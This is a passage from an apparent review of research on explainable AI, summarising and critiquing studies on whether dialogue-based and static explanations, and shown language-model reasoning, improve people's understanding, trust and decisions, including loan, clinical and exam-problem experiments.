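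In SimXAI and TalkToModel, the language model answers questions about another model. Neither system explains how the language model itself reasons, which is what the doctor with the gout patient wants to know. A developer could still adapt their method for this purpose. If the doctor asks whether the wedding affected the diagnosis, the system could remove it from the case, run the language model several more times, and report how often the diagnosis changes. As with Bolla and colleagues' deletion test, this test would require rerunning the original case for comparison, and an unchanged diagnosis wouldn't prove that the model had ignored the wedding.

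## Do people understand or decide better when they can ask questions?

Experiments comparing dialogue-based with static explanations suggest that dialogue can help people understand a system, but there is little evidence that it improves their decisions. People may also come to trust a system more without understanding it any better. Few studies have measured understanding, decision quality and trust together.

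### Logic-based systems

Xu and colleagues ran a small user study comparing their dialogue about Covid-19 rules with the program's proof trees, and they call the results encouraging. One measure was whether people found the point on which they differed from the program. This measure favours the dialogue, which ends by naming a difference that the proof tree for a failed conclusion doesn't show. Any advantage could therefore come from this extra information rather than from being able to ask questions.

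*An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering* (Hecham, Arioua and colleagues, 2017) tested explanations of how a program answers questions when its facts contradict each other. In one invented case, Jude is a snake and a puma. All snakes wear sunglasses, all pumas wear running shoes, and nothing can be both animals. The program answers yes only if the answer would be yes whichever of the conflicting facts is wrong. Asked whether Jude wears sunglasses, it answers no, because Jude might not be a snake.

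Of 84 first-year computer science students, 41 read one-line explanations such as "No, because Jude is a puma". The other 43 read scripted conversations, such as one in which Alice objects that Jude is a snake and Bob explains the conflict. Everyone then answered a new question about the same case, such as whether Jude wears running shoes. Over seven cases, the first group got 69.3% right and the second 67.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

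Some students had objected to Bob's flat assertion that Jude was a puma, so in a second experiment, with 38 new students, Bob said that Jude was "possibly" a puma. The dialogue group got 77.3% right and the one-line group 58.5%. Hecham and colleagues conclude that dialogue works better as long as it clearly conveys what the explainer means.

The evidence for this is thin. Bob's new lines also gave a reason, that it is safer to assume Jude isn't wearing sunglasses when both facts are possible. This nearly states the program's general rule, and the other group got no equivalent sentence. The one-line explanation hadn't changed, yet the students who read it scored 11 points lower than those in the first experiment, which accounts for more than half of the gap between the two groups. Their score was barely above the 57% they would have got by always answering no. The students only read a conversation,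 so neither experiment can show whether asking questions helps.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues let people choose their questions, but only from a fixed list. In April 2024 they recruited 200 people online and showed them a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first guessed the incomes of ten people without help. Participants then studied ten similar cases with the model's predictions and explanations, and after each case they predicted what the model would do with a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the model's answers for the first ten people.

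One group got all the explanations at once in a written report while studying the cases. The other group got them by clicking on questions, such as which attributes mattered most for the person in the case or what would happen if a single attribute changed.

The group that chose questions did better on the final predictions (*p* = 0.004). Judging by the published test statistic, a randomly chosen member of that group would have outscored a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. The groups didn't differ in how well they thought they understood the model or in how confident they were, so the people who learned more apparently didn't notice. The groups also did equally well on the altered cases during the study phase. The experiment didn't measure trust, and participants didn't make decisions with the model's help.

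The result is based on 107 of the 200 participants, 53 who chose questions and 54 who read the report. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly or didn't complete the study. They also excluded anyone who justified their final answers by "work life balance", a random value the researchers had added that had no effect on the predictions. This last rule is risky because it removes people who misunderstood the model, and the final test measures how well people understood it. The two groups ended up almost the same size, which makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

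Among those who chose questions, the people who asked more about individual attributes tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51). The questions may not have caused the higher scores, because more motivated people may both ask more and learn more. The best performers typically started with the most important attributes and then asked what would happen if one of them changed. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the answers to these what-if questions as the least useful, so asking people which explanations they like may be a poor way to choose which ones to provide.

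Both groups had access to the same kinds of explanation, so extra information probably doesn't explain the difference. Having to pick a question may have made people think about what they wanted to know. Reading one answer at a time may also have helped, in which case a report that showed its contents step by step might work just as well.

### Discussing an explanation with a chatbot

In *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people from outside AI had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same answers for the pictures shown, so participants could compare them only by their explanations. Participants first saw static explanations, which highlighted the parts of a picture that had counted towards the classification, and could then type any question they liked.

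A third of the participants then discussed an explanation with LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text. Another third talked to EMCEE, a version of LLaVA that the researchers had trained further on artificial conversations about explanations. The rest reread the material for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations. Everyone then repeated the task and the questionnaire. The figures below average the results for four methods of explanation. In each group, five people had seen each method.

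| Before → after | Reread the material | Talked to LLaVA-1.5 | Talked to EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best classifier | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.2 → 4.1 | 3.9 → 4.7 | 3.9 → 5.2 |
| Trust in the explanations, out of 7 | 4.1 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 4.4 | 4.1 → 5.0 |

In this study, understanding and trust both rose. Extra time is unlikely to be the cause, because the control group had 15 minutes to reread its material. But the conversations also gave people new information. Of the 358 questions people asked, 87 were about basics such as what a deep learning model is, and the control group's material may not have answered them. A page of common questions and answers might have helped that group too.

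Zhang and colleagues designed the choice of classifier as a test of understanding rather than of decision-making. They selected pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations, and they acknowledge that explanations don't always help people choose a model. In ordinary use, a classifier may highlight all the right parts of an animal and still be less accurate than another. Someone who had learned to pick the classifier with the most sensible-looking explanation would then choose the less accurate one.

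Trust rose in both groups, but it wasn't always deserved either. Three annotators checked a sample of the chatbots' answers and judged about 83% of EMCEE's and 72% of LLaVA's to be factually correct.

### Chatbot or dashboard in healthcare

Other studies have compared chatbots with dashboards, which present explanations as charts and controls that users can click through. Dashboard users also choose what to look at, so these studies test whether conversation is better than another way of getting explanations on request.

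Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, made such a comparison with people who worked or were training in healthcare. Each participant used both interfaces to answer questions about a program that predicts heart disease from 13 measurements. Both interfaces used the same program and methods of explanation. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation, so they report no tests of statistical significance.

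Answers differed most clearly between the two interfaces when participants were asked which feature had contributed most to the prediction for a particular patient. With the chatbot, four of the five gave the right feature. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which one the question meant. Everyone answered correctly with both interfaces when asked what the program predicted for a patient, or how the prediction would change if one measurement were different.

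Participants also found the chatbot easier and clearer, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. The median difference was also two points for how well they thought they understood the system, but zero for trust. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which only ran the conversation. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the medical predictions by how well the chatbot writes.

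In follow-up interviews, three participants all recommended combining the two interfaces. Barbu and colleagues present the study as a guide to design, which is reasonable given that it had only five participants. They didn't test whether either interface helped participants recognise a wrong prediction.

### Loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the fullest test of decisions. In it, 306 people each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They decided on each applicant alone, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right about seven of the ten. In a pilot study, people who judged the same applications without AI advice got about 60% right.

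One group saw the recommendations without explanations, and another could explore explanations on a dashboard. A third group clicked on questions in a chat and got fixed replies. A fourth used the same chat with added prompts about the features they had relied on in their own first decision, intended to make them think more critically. The last group typed questions to an assistant based on GPT-4, which could retrieve the same five types of explanation as the other interfaces and paraphrase them.

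| | No explanations | Dashboard | Button chat | Button chat with prompts | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 85% | 87% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Wrong first decision corrected when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
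| Right first decision kept when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The paper does not report the two rows on accepted answers, but they follow from its averages for accuracy and agreement with the AI. People with explanations accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Those with the dashboard accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate (86% and 85%), and the GPT-4 group accepted wrong answers slightly more often. The differences in accuracy between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, and every group would have done better by accepting all ten recommendations.

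He and colleagues state in their abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding and more trust than the dashboard, but their statistical tests don't support this. The dashboard and the two button chats didn't differ significantly in how well people thought they understood the AI. Groups differed on only one trust scale, which measured how understandable and predictable the AI seemed. People with the dashboard or a button chat scored higher on it than people without explanations, but the dashboard and chat groups didn't differ significantly. In their discussion, the researchers acknowledge that no significant result favoured conversation over the dashboard.

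They also measured understanding more directly, by comparing the three features each person named as most important with the features that had most influenced the AI. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the groups with the dashboard or the button chats. It was also significantly more likely than the dashboard group to abandon a correct first decision when the AI was wrong. Judging by the table, it did this more often than the button-chat groups too, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

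The prompts in the fourth group had no clear effect. With them, people accepted slightly fewer of the AI's answers than with the plain button chat, but the drop was as large for right answers as for wrong ones.

### An illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues suggest that explanations led people to rely too much on the AI by creating an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think one understands how something works in more detail than one does. For example, many people believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it step by step. On this account, the charts and answers made people feel that they understood the AI, so they trusted its recommendations. A fluent conversation would make them feel this more strongly without helping them understand the AI any better.

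The researchers didn't test whether people in the loan study overestimated their understanding of the AI. Psychologists usually test this by having people rate their understanding, explain the mechanism in detail and then rate their understanding again. A drop in the second rating shows that the first was too high. Nobody in the loan study had to explain how the AI worked.

The indirect evidence is mixed. The GPT-4 group's poor score for naming the AI's main features fits an illusion of understanding only if its members still felt they understood the AI as well as the others did, and the test of self-rated understanding didn't include that group. The correlations across participants don't help much either. When the AI was wrong, people who said the explanations had improved their understanding were less likely to keep a correct first decision (a correlation of −0.29). So were people who did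 better at naming the features the AI had used (−0.30). If an illusion were the main cause, people with a more accurate picture of the AI should have been less likely to give up correct decisions.

A simpler explanation is that people took the mere availability of reasons as a sign that the AI was competent, whether or not they thought they understood it. Fluent answers could also have made it seem competent. The study can't distinguish these possibilities from an illusion of understanding.

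### Why understanding may not help

A person can learn how a model works without learning when it is wrong. Suppose a loan model relies heavily on credit history and approves an applicant who has a spotless record but wants to borrow far more than they could repay. Someone who has studied the model will correctly predict the approval, but to recognize it as a mistake they need to know something about lending, which the explanations may not have taught them. They could get full marks on a test like the one Mindlin and colleagues used and still accept the model's mistakes.

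Understanding a program better can even make its mistakes easier to accept. If a doctor knows that a program relies on cholesterol and sees a high cholesterol figure in a patient's record, the doctor may find the prediction reasonable and not check further. The explanation shows that the program behaved as usual, but it doesn't show that the program failed to consider an important symptom.

Whether more knowledge of the subject helps depends on how people get it. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding* (2025), Feustel, Schindler and colleagues built a chatbot that could add background facts to its explanations of a prediction. If a credit decision depended heavily on the applicant's bank account, for example, the chatbot could explain why lenders like to see a salary paid in directly. The researchers gave each of 80 participants either a properly trained AI or one trained on data with all the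 right answers reversed. They expected the background facts to help people spot the faulty AI.

Each participant had one conversation about credit and one about diabetes, with background facts available in only one of them. In the credit task, people who received background facts agreed more with the faulty AI (an average of 4.15 out of 5) than people who didn't (3.30). The two groups agreed with the sound AI almost equally (3.67 and 3.56). In the diabetes task, background facts made no difference to agreement with the faulty AI. People who received them agreed more with the sound AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

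The credit result is only suggestive. It comes from 13 conversations with background facts and 27 without, and when the facts were available, users chose whether to ask for them. People who already found the AI convincing may have been more likely to ask. The study also didn't compare the chatbot with static explanations. The effect is still plausible, because the chatbot's statements about lenders may well be true and would sound equally convincing whether the prediction was right or wrong.

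These facts are much like the support, or justification, that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. But a good justification for a general rule doesn't show that a program has applied the rule correctly in a particular case. Feustel and colleagues warn that structured arguments of this kind may lead people to accept wrong decisions uncritically.

Explanations are also limited in how much they can help people who know less than the AI. Participants in the loan study would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI's advice, so some of what counts as overreliance was a reasonable policy that failed on three applications. To do better than the AI, they would have needed a way to recognise those three, and more detail about how it weighed income or credit history wouldn't necessarily have given them one.

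### Time, effort and fluency

In the loan study, the GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long as the group without explanations, and almost twice as long as the dashboard group. Some of the extra time may have gone into careful thought, but people may also have become tired, or reluctant to ignore advice after putting so much work into it. Chat users had to open at least two explanations for each application before they could move on. The dashboard group might also have behaved differently if it had spent an hour on the task.

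The GPT-4 chat differed from the button chats in several ways. Its answers were more fluent, and people could ask whatever they liked, so they didn't look at the same explanations. The button chat presented its options in a fixed order, and its users opened the charts showing how a single feature affects predictions 13.5 times on average, compared with 3.6 times in the GPT-4 group. Some people asked GPT-4 whether it thought an applicant was creditworthy, which can turn an explanation into a second recommendation. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to the original experiment, so its members may have differed from the others. Any of these differences could explain the group's poor results, so it would be premature to blame fluency alone.

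Nobody has yet reported that asking questions improves understanding when time and information are both held constant. Zhang and colleagues found a gain with time kept roughly equal, but not information. Mindlin and colleagues also found a gain and kept the information nearly equal, but they don't say how long each group took.

Effort is harder to treat as a nuisance, because dialogue may help people learn by making them work out what to ask. But conversation isn't the only way to get people to make an effort. In the income study, everyone, including the people who got a written report, had to predict the model's answer before seeing any explanation.

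All these experiments used dialogue to explain a set of rules or a separate predictive model, and the explanations came from the rules themselves or from calculations on the model. Nobody asked a language model about its own reasoning, as most chatbot users do. A language model's answers about its reasoning can be just as fluent without any such calculation behind them, so the gains in understanding may not carry over.

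## Do explanations raise trust, accuracy or both?

In most experiments on explanations of AI advice, the system gives its answer with a stated reason, a list of the most important features, or a coloured overlay on an image, and the person decides what to do without any conversation. Researchers in the expert-systems era judged such explanations by whether people accepted the advice. Later researchers also tested whether people made better decisions, and their results are much less encouraging.

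### When acceptance counted as success

In August 1980 Stanford held a course for physicians on medical computing. Edward Shortliffe, who had written the debugging command behind MYCIN's WHY, and his colleague Randy Teach took the opportunity to ask physicians what they wanted from programs that give medical advice. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report answers from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for the course, and 61 came from Stanford's faculty and nearby practices and had not. They rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), including these:

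| The program should | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

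Physicians rated explanation highest and perfect accuracy near the bottom. But the only two statements about accuracy required that the program never make a mistake, so the ratings don't show that physicians cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Nobody asked them to choose between a program that explains itself and one that is right more often. Almost half had no experience with computers, so many were rating a feature they had never used. They gave only moderate support to programs that think like physicians, and they disagreed more about that than about explanations.

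*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested whether explanations change professionals' minds. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which offered three types of explanation: a trace of the steps behind a conclusion, a justification giving the grounds for a step, and a strategy explanation describing the overall approach. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' beliefs the most. This fits Clancey's complaint that MYCIN's rules lacked support.

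Ye and Johnson judged an explanation by whether it moved auditors towards the system's conclusion. That is a reasonable measure as long as the conclusion is right. But they expected their findings to carry over to fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields, a convincing justification might lead people to accept a wrong conclusion just as readily as a right one.

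### A small link with trust

Other researchers have measured trust, usually with questionnaires. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, and the correlation can't show that explanations caused the extra trust.

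Explanations sometimes lower trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while those that were confusing, demanding or badly suited to the task could leave it unchanged or reduce it. An explanation that reveals a bad reason for a prediction should lower trust, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily a failure.

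A rise in trust is not necessarily a success either. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) ran experiments in which people rated their trust in an AI as they made a series of decisions, and grouped the decisions by the person's latest rating. Over-reliance rose with trust, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 depending on the task, while under-reliance fell (−0.74 to −0.90). Group averages correlate more strongly than individual decisions do, so these figures overstate how well trust predicts any one decision. Still, they suggest that an explanation that simply raises everyone's trust would lead people to wrongly reject fewer answers but wrongly accept more.

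### Right and wrong advice

To find out whether explanations do more than that, researchers have to look at right and wrong advice separately. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, did so in experiments with 1,626 people recruited online. They suspected that earlier experiments had made explanations look better than they were, because the AI in those experiments had been more accurate than the participants. Their examples include these:

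| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Answering questions about nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In each case people would have done better by accepting every answer, so explanations could raise accuracy just by making them agree more often.

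Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, and the AI classified 84% of them correctly. Others answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI answered 65% of these correctly. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases chosen either by a program that estimates which words influenced the AI or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote short arguments.

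On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answers and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer. The people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but in none of the three tasks did any explanation significantly improve on showing just the AI's answers and confidence.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects are not visible in the overall averages. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about five points on the other eight.

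On the book reviews, however, people were about 5% more accurate with an explanation than with confidence alone when the AI was wrong. The abstract's statement that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness" is therefore too general. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on the reviews without help, and that seeing a few obvious ones may have made them wary. Participants also found out after every question whether they had been right, which would have helped them learn when to ignore the AI, whereas a doctor may not find out for weeks, if ever.

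The LSAT explanations were plausible but not faithful. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for each option they needed to explain, including wrong ones. These arguments had no connection with how the AI had chosen its answer, so a reader could hardly use them to find a fault in its reasoning. But unfaithfulness can't be the whole problem, because highlights derived from the AI itself had the same effect with the beer reviews.

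Participants liked some of the explanations even though these did not make them more accurate. In one version, a researcher picked the highlights, and the system also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw this version said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A company that chose between the two designs by surveying users would have picked the explanations.

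### Many experiments together

The largest combined analysis of such experiments on older systems is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to either figure. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

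This is a fairly weak test of explanations because it compares experiments that included them with others that didn't, and these also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied so much that a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. We'd also expect an average near zero if explanations help when the AI's advice is right and do harm when it is wrong, as they did with the beer reviews.

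Haag (2026) made a more direct comparison in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI). The analysis covers 27 articles about tasks in which people choose between fixed options. In data from 7,706 participants, people performed only slightly better with AI advice and explanations than with AI advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even this small average gain may be too high. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed important features, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the prediction.

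The newest analysis seems to contradict the 2024 result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This time, however, AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

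That doesn't show that explanations help people judge the AI's output. People may simply have accepted more of it, which would fit with the gains being larger when the AI was the stronger partner. The paper reports no similar link between explanations and doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

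The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a more consistent effect of skill. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one experiment they discuss, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but their combined score was 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, experts might get more out of explanations than people recruited online.

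### Clinicians given a biased AI

A trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the researchers, Sarah Jabbour and Michael Sjoding, discuss the results in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

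Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six more with an AI model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers deliberately used a systematically biased model. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
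| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The explanations didn't prevent the harm. With the biased AI, clinicians who had explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't (95% confidence interval: 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). This rules out a full recovery of the lost accuracy, which would have required a gain of about 11 points, but not a modest benefit. Unlike the highlights on the beer reviews, the explanations showed no sign of making wrong advice more persuasive.

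The figures also give a rough estimate of what share of the AI's predictions could come from the biased model before the AI did more harm than good. Without explanations, the limit is about one in five, because 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is about 0.2. With explanations, it is about one in three, but the trial isn't precise enough to show that the two limits really differ.

Jabbour thinks clinicians had to understand both the explanation itself and what it meant about the model. Even a clinician who knows a lot about lungs may have little idea how to read an overlay, and may see that it marks part of a lung without knowing what this implies about the prediction. Kaufman and Kirsh pointed out that such an image doesn't show why the region matters.

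### Overlays on scans

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations from AI that interprets medical images. Most of the explanations used overlays or other marks to show what had influenced the prediction. The table counts only the studies that explicitly measured an outcome.

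| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed, none or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Clinicians trusted the AI or felt confident | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Clinicians made better decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Clinicians were less likely to accept wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The count for better decisions is probably too favourable. One of the positive examples gives good evidence that an AI's predictions improved accuracy, but almost none that its explanations did. In this experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanatory overlay. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the overlay was added. The last 0.8 points were not statistically significant and, because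 the overlays came last, could reflect practice or another look at the scans.

Most of the other studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias. The better studies are less encouraging. In the only one to test an AI during live clinical work, 45 emergency physicians received accurate predictions with overlays but didn't change their diagnoses. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more elaborate explanations were harder to understand, had no effect on trust and made diagnoses worse. A third study found that 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood an explanation.

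Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. In one, researchers selected cases that the AI had got wrong, and clinicians went along with it in 86% of them. In another, explanations increased confidence in right and wrong predictions alike. The two positive results came from systems designed to make clinicians question the advice. Overreliance also occurs outside imaging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that ten of 57 studies described problems such as overreliance or a tendency to look for evidence that confirms a first impression.

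Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, with an AI that explained its estimates by comparing the image with typical examples. The effects on trust, reliance and accuracy varied between sonographers. A hospital that tested such a system on a few staff could easily get a misleading result.

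### What physicians look for in an argument

A language model can write an argument much like a colleague's, whereas an overlay shows only where a program found its evidence. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what physicians value in such arguments. Six language models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked through nine invented cases, and three physicians also worked through each one. The models and physicians questioned a simulated patient, gave a diagnosis with reasons and proposed a treatment. The researchers put all the answers into a uniform style, and 37 other physicians ranked and scored them on seven qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and soundness of reasoning.

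Physicians generally thought more highly of models that scored better on standard medical tests, but this link weakened as scores rose, until higher scores made little difference. The physicians may have been unable to see the improvement, or the tests may measure abilities that matter less in practice.

In preliminary interviews with 11 physicians, several valued a correct diagnosis above everything else. One said that if the diagnosis was wrong, "even the clearest inquiry logic won't help". Ratings of accuracy and of reasoning also had a correlation of 0.76. This may be simply because good reasoning leads to correct diagnoses, but physicians may also judge reasoning to be sound partly because they agree with its conclusion.

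If physicians judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion, it will help them least when they are unsure of the diagnosis and need help most. A physician who already knows the diagnosis can check the argument against it, but one who is unsure has only a first impression, and an AI that shares that impression will seem to reason well even if both are wrong. Xu, Wu and colleagues didn't test this, because nobody in their study had to treat a patient using a model's advice. They measured how capable the models seemed, which may differ from how often physicians would follow their advice.

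A study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests that explanations can affect trust and accuracy differently. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports that clinicians in the study found an AI more useful, and felt more confident, when it listed the features behind its recommendation. Yet Xu, Wu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that current explanations do little to make clinicians rely on AI.

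### Where explanations helped

Some experiments report clear benefits, but their conditions differ in important ways. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study of remote diagnosis in which participants received only correct advice. The improvement in accuracy is therefore evidence that explanations increased acceptance of the advice, much like Ye and Johnson's result with auditors. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have had a different effect.

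*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), a study at ETH Zurich, found the most striking benefit. Its result is harder to dismiss because the participants were experts doing realistic tasks, and the study compared an AI that provided heat maps with one that gave no explanation. In a manufacturing task, the heat maps reduced the median error rate to a fifth. We can't tell from this ratio how many errors people avoided, since the rate could have fallen from 5% to 1% or from 50% to 10%. But the effect is much larger than the small average in Haag's analysis.

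The neurosurgeons were also experts looking at images with overlays, but they gained almost nothing. One possible reason is that a factory inspector can often check an explanation. If a heat map marks a corner of a product as faulty, the inspector can look there and see a scratch or a missing part. A mark on a brain scan may direct a surgeon to the right place without showing what the abnormality is, or to a place the surgeon has already examined. Neither experiment tested this possibility, and the tasks differed in other ways, including how well people did without explanations.

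*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports a different kind of benefit in two experiments where experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability to do the task, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively.

Here the explanation came before the work and described the AI as a whole. It didn't argue for any particular answer, so it couldn't make a wrong answer more convincing the way highlights did for the beer reviews. The experts also used it to decide who should do a task, and an explanation that helps with that decision may be useless for deciding whether to believe an answer the AI has already given.

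Explanations have also been used for teaching, with modest results. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* looks back on a project, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, that used explanations to teach people to identify bird species, among other things. The team found only limited benefits from presenting explanations alongside answers. Other teams in the programme were getting better results when people could interact with the explanations, so the project began letting users edit an explanation to change what the system did.

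## Does showing a model's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

Users may see a language model's reasoning as a full trace, a summary or a justification written afterwards. Palod and colleagues compare these forms on the same kind of problem.

### Answers that readers couldn't check

The researchers recruited high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow a scientific argument but couldn't find the answer themselves, since anyone who can solve a problem doesn't need the explanation. They gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each wrong judgment.

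Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the question and R1's answer. Another also saw R1's full trace, which can run to several hundred words, and a third saw a short summary of it. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth read reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups without seeing R1's trace, so those explanations were reconstructed.

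| | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 46.9% |
| Correct judgements | 53.1% | 60.5% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 47.3% | 41.9% | 43.6% | 43.9% | 40.9% |

Other figures in the paper differ slightly but show the same pattern. For example, they include an accuracy of 53.8% with the answer alone, and they imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers in that group and 55% with the full trace.

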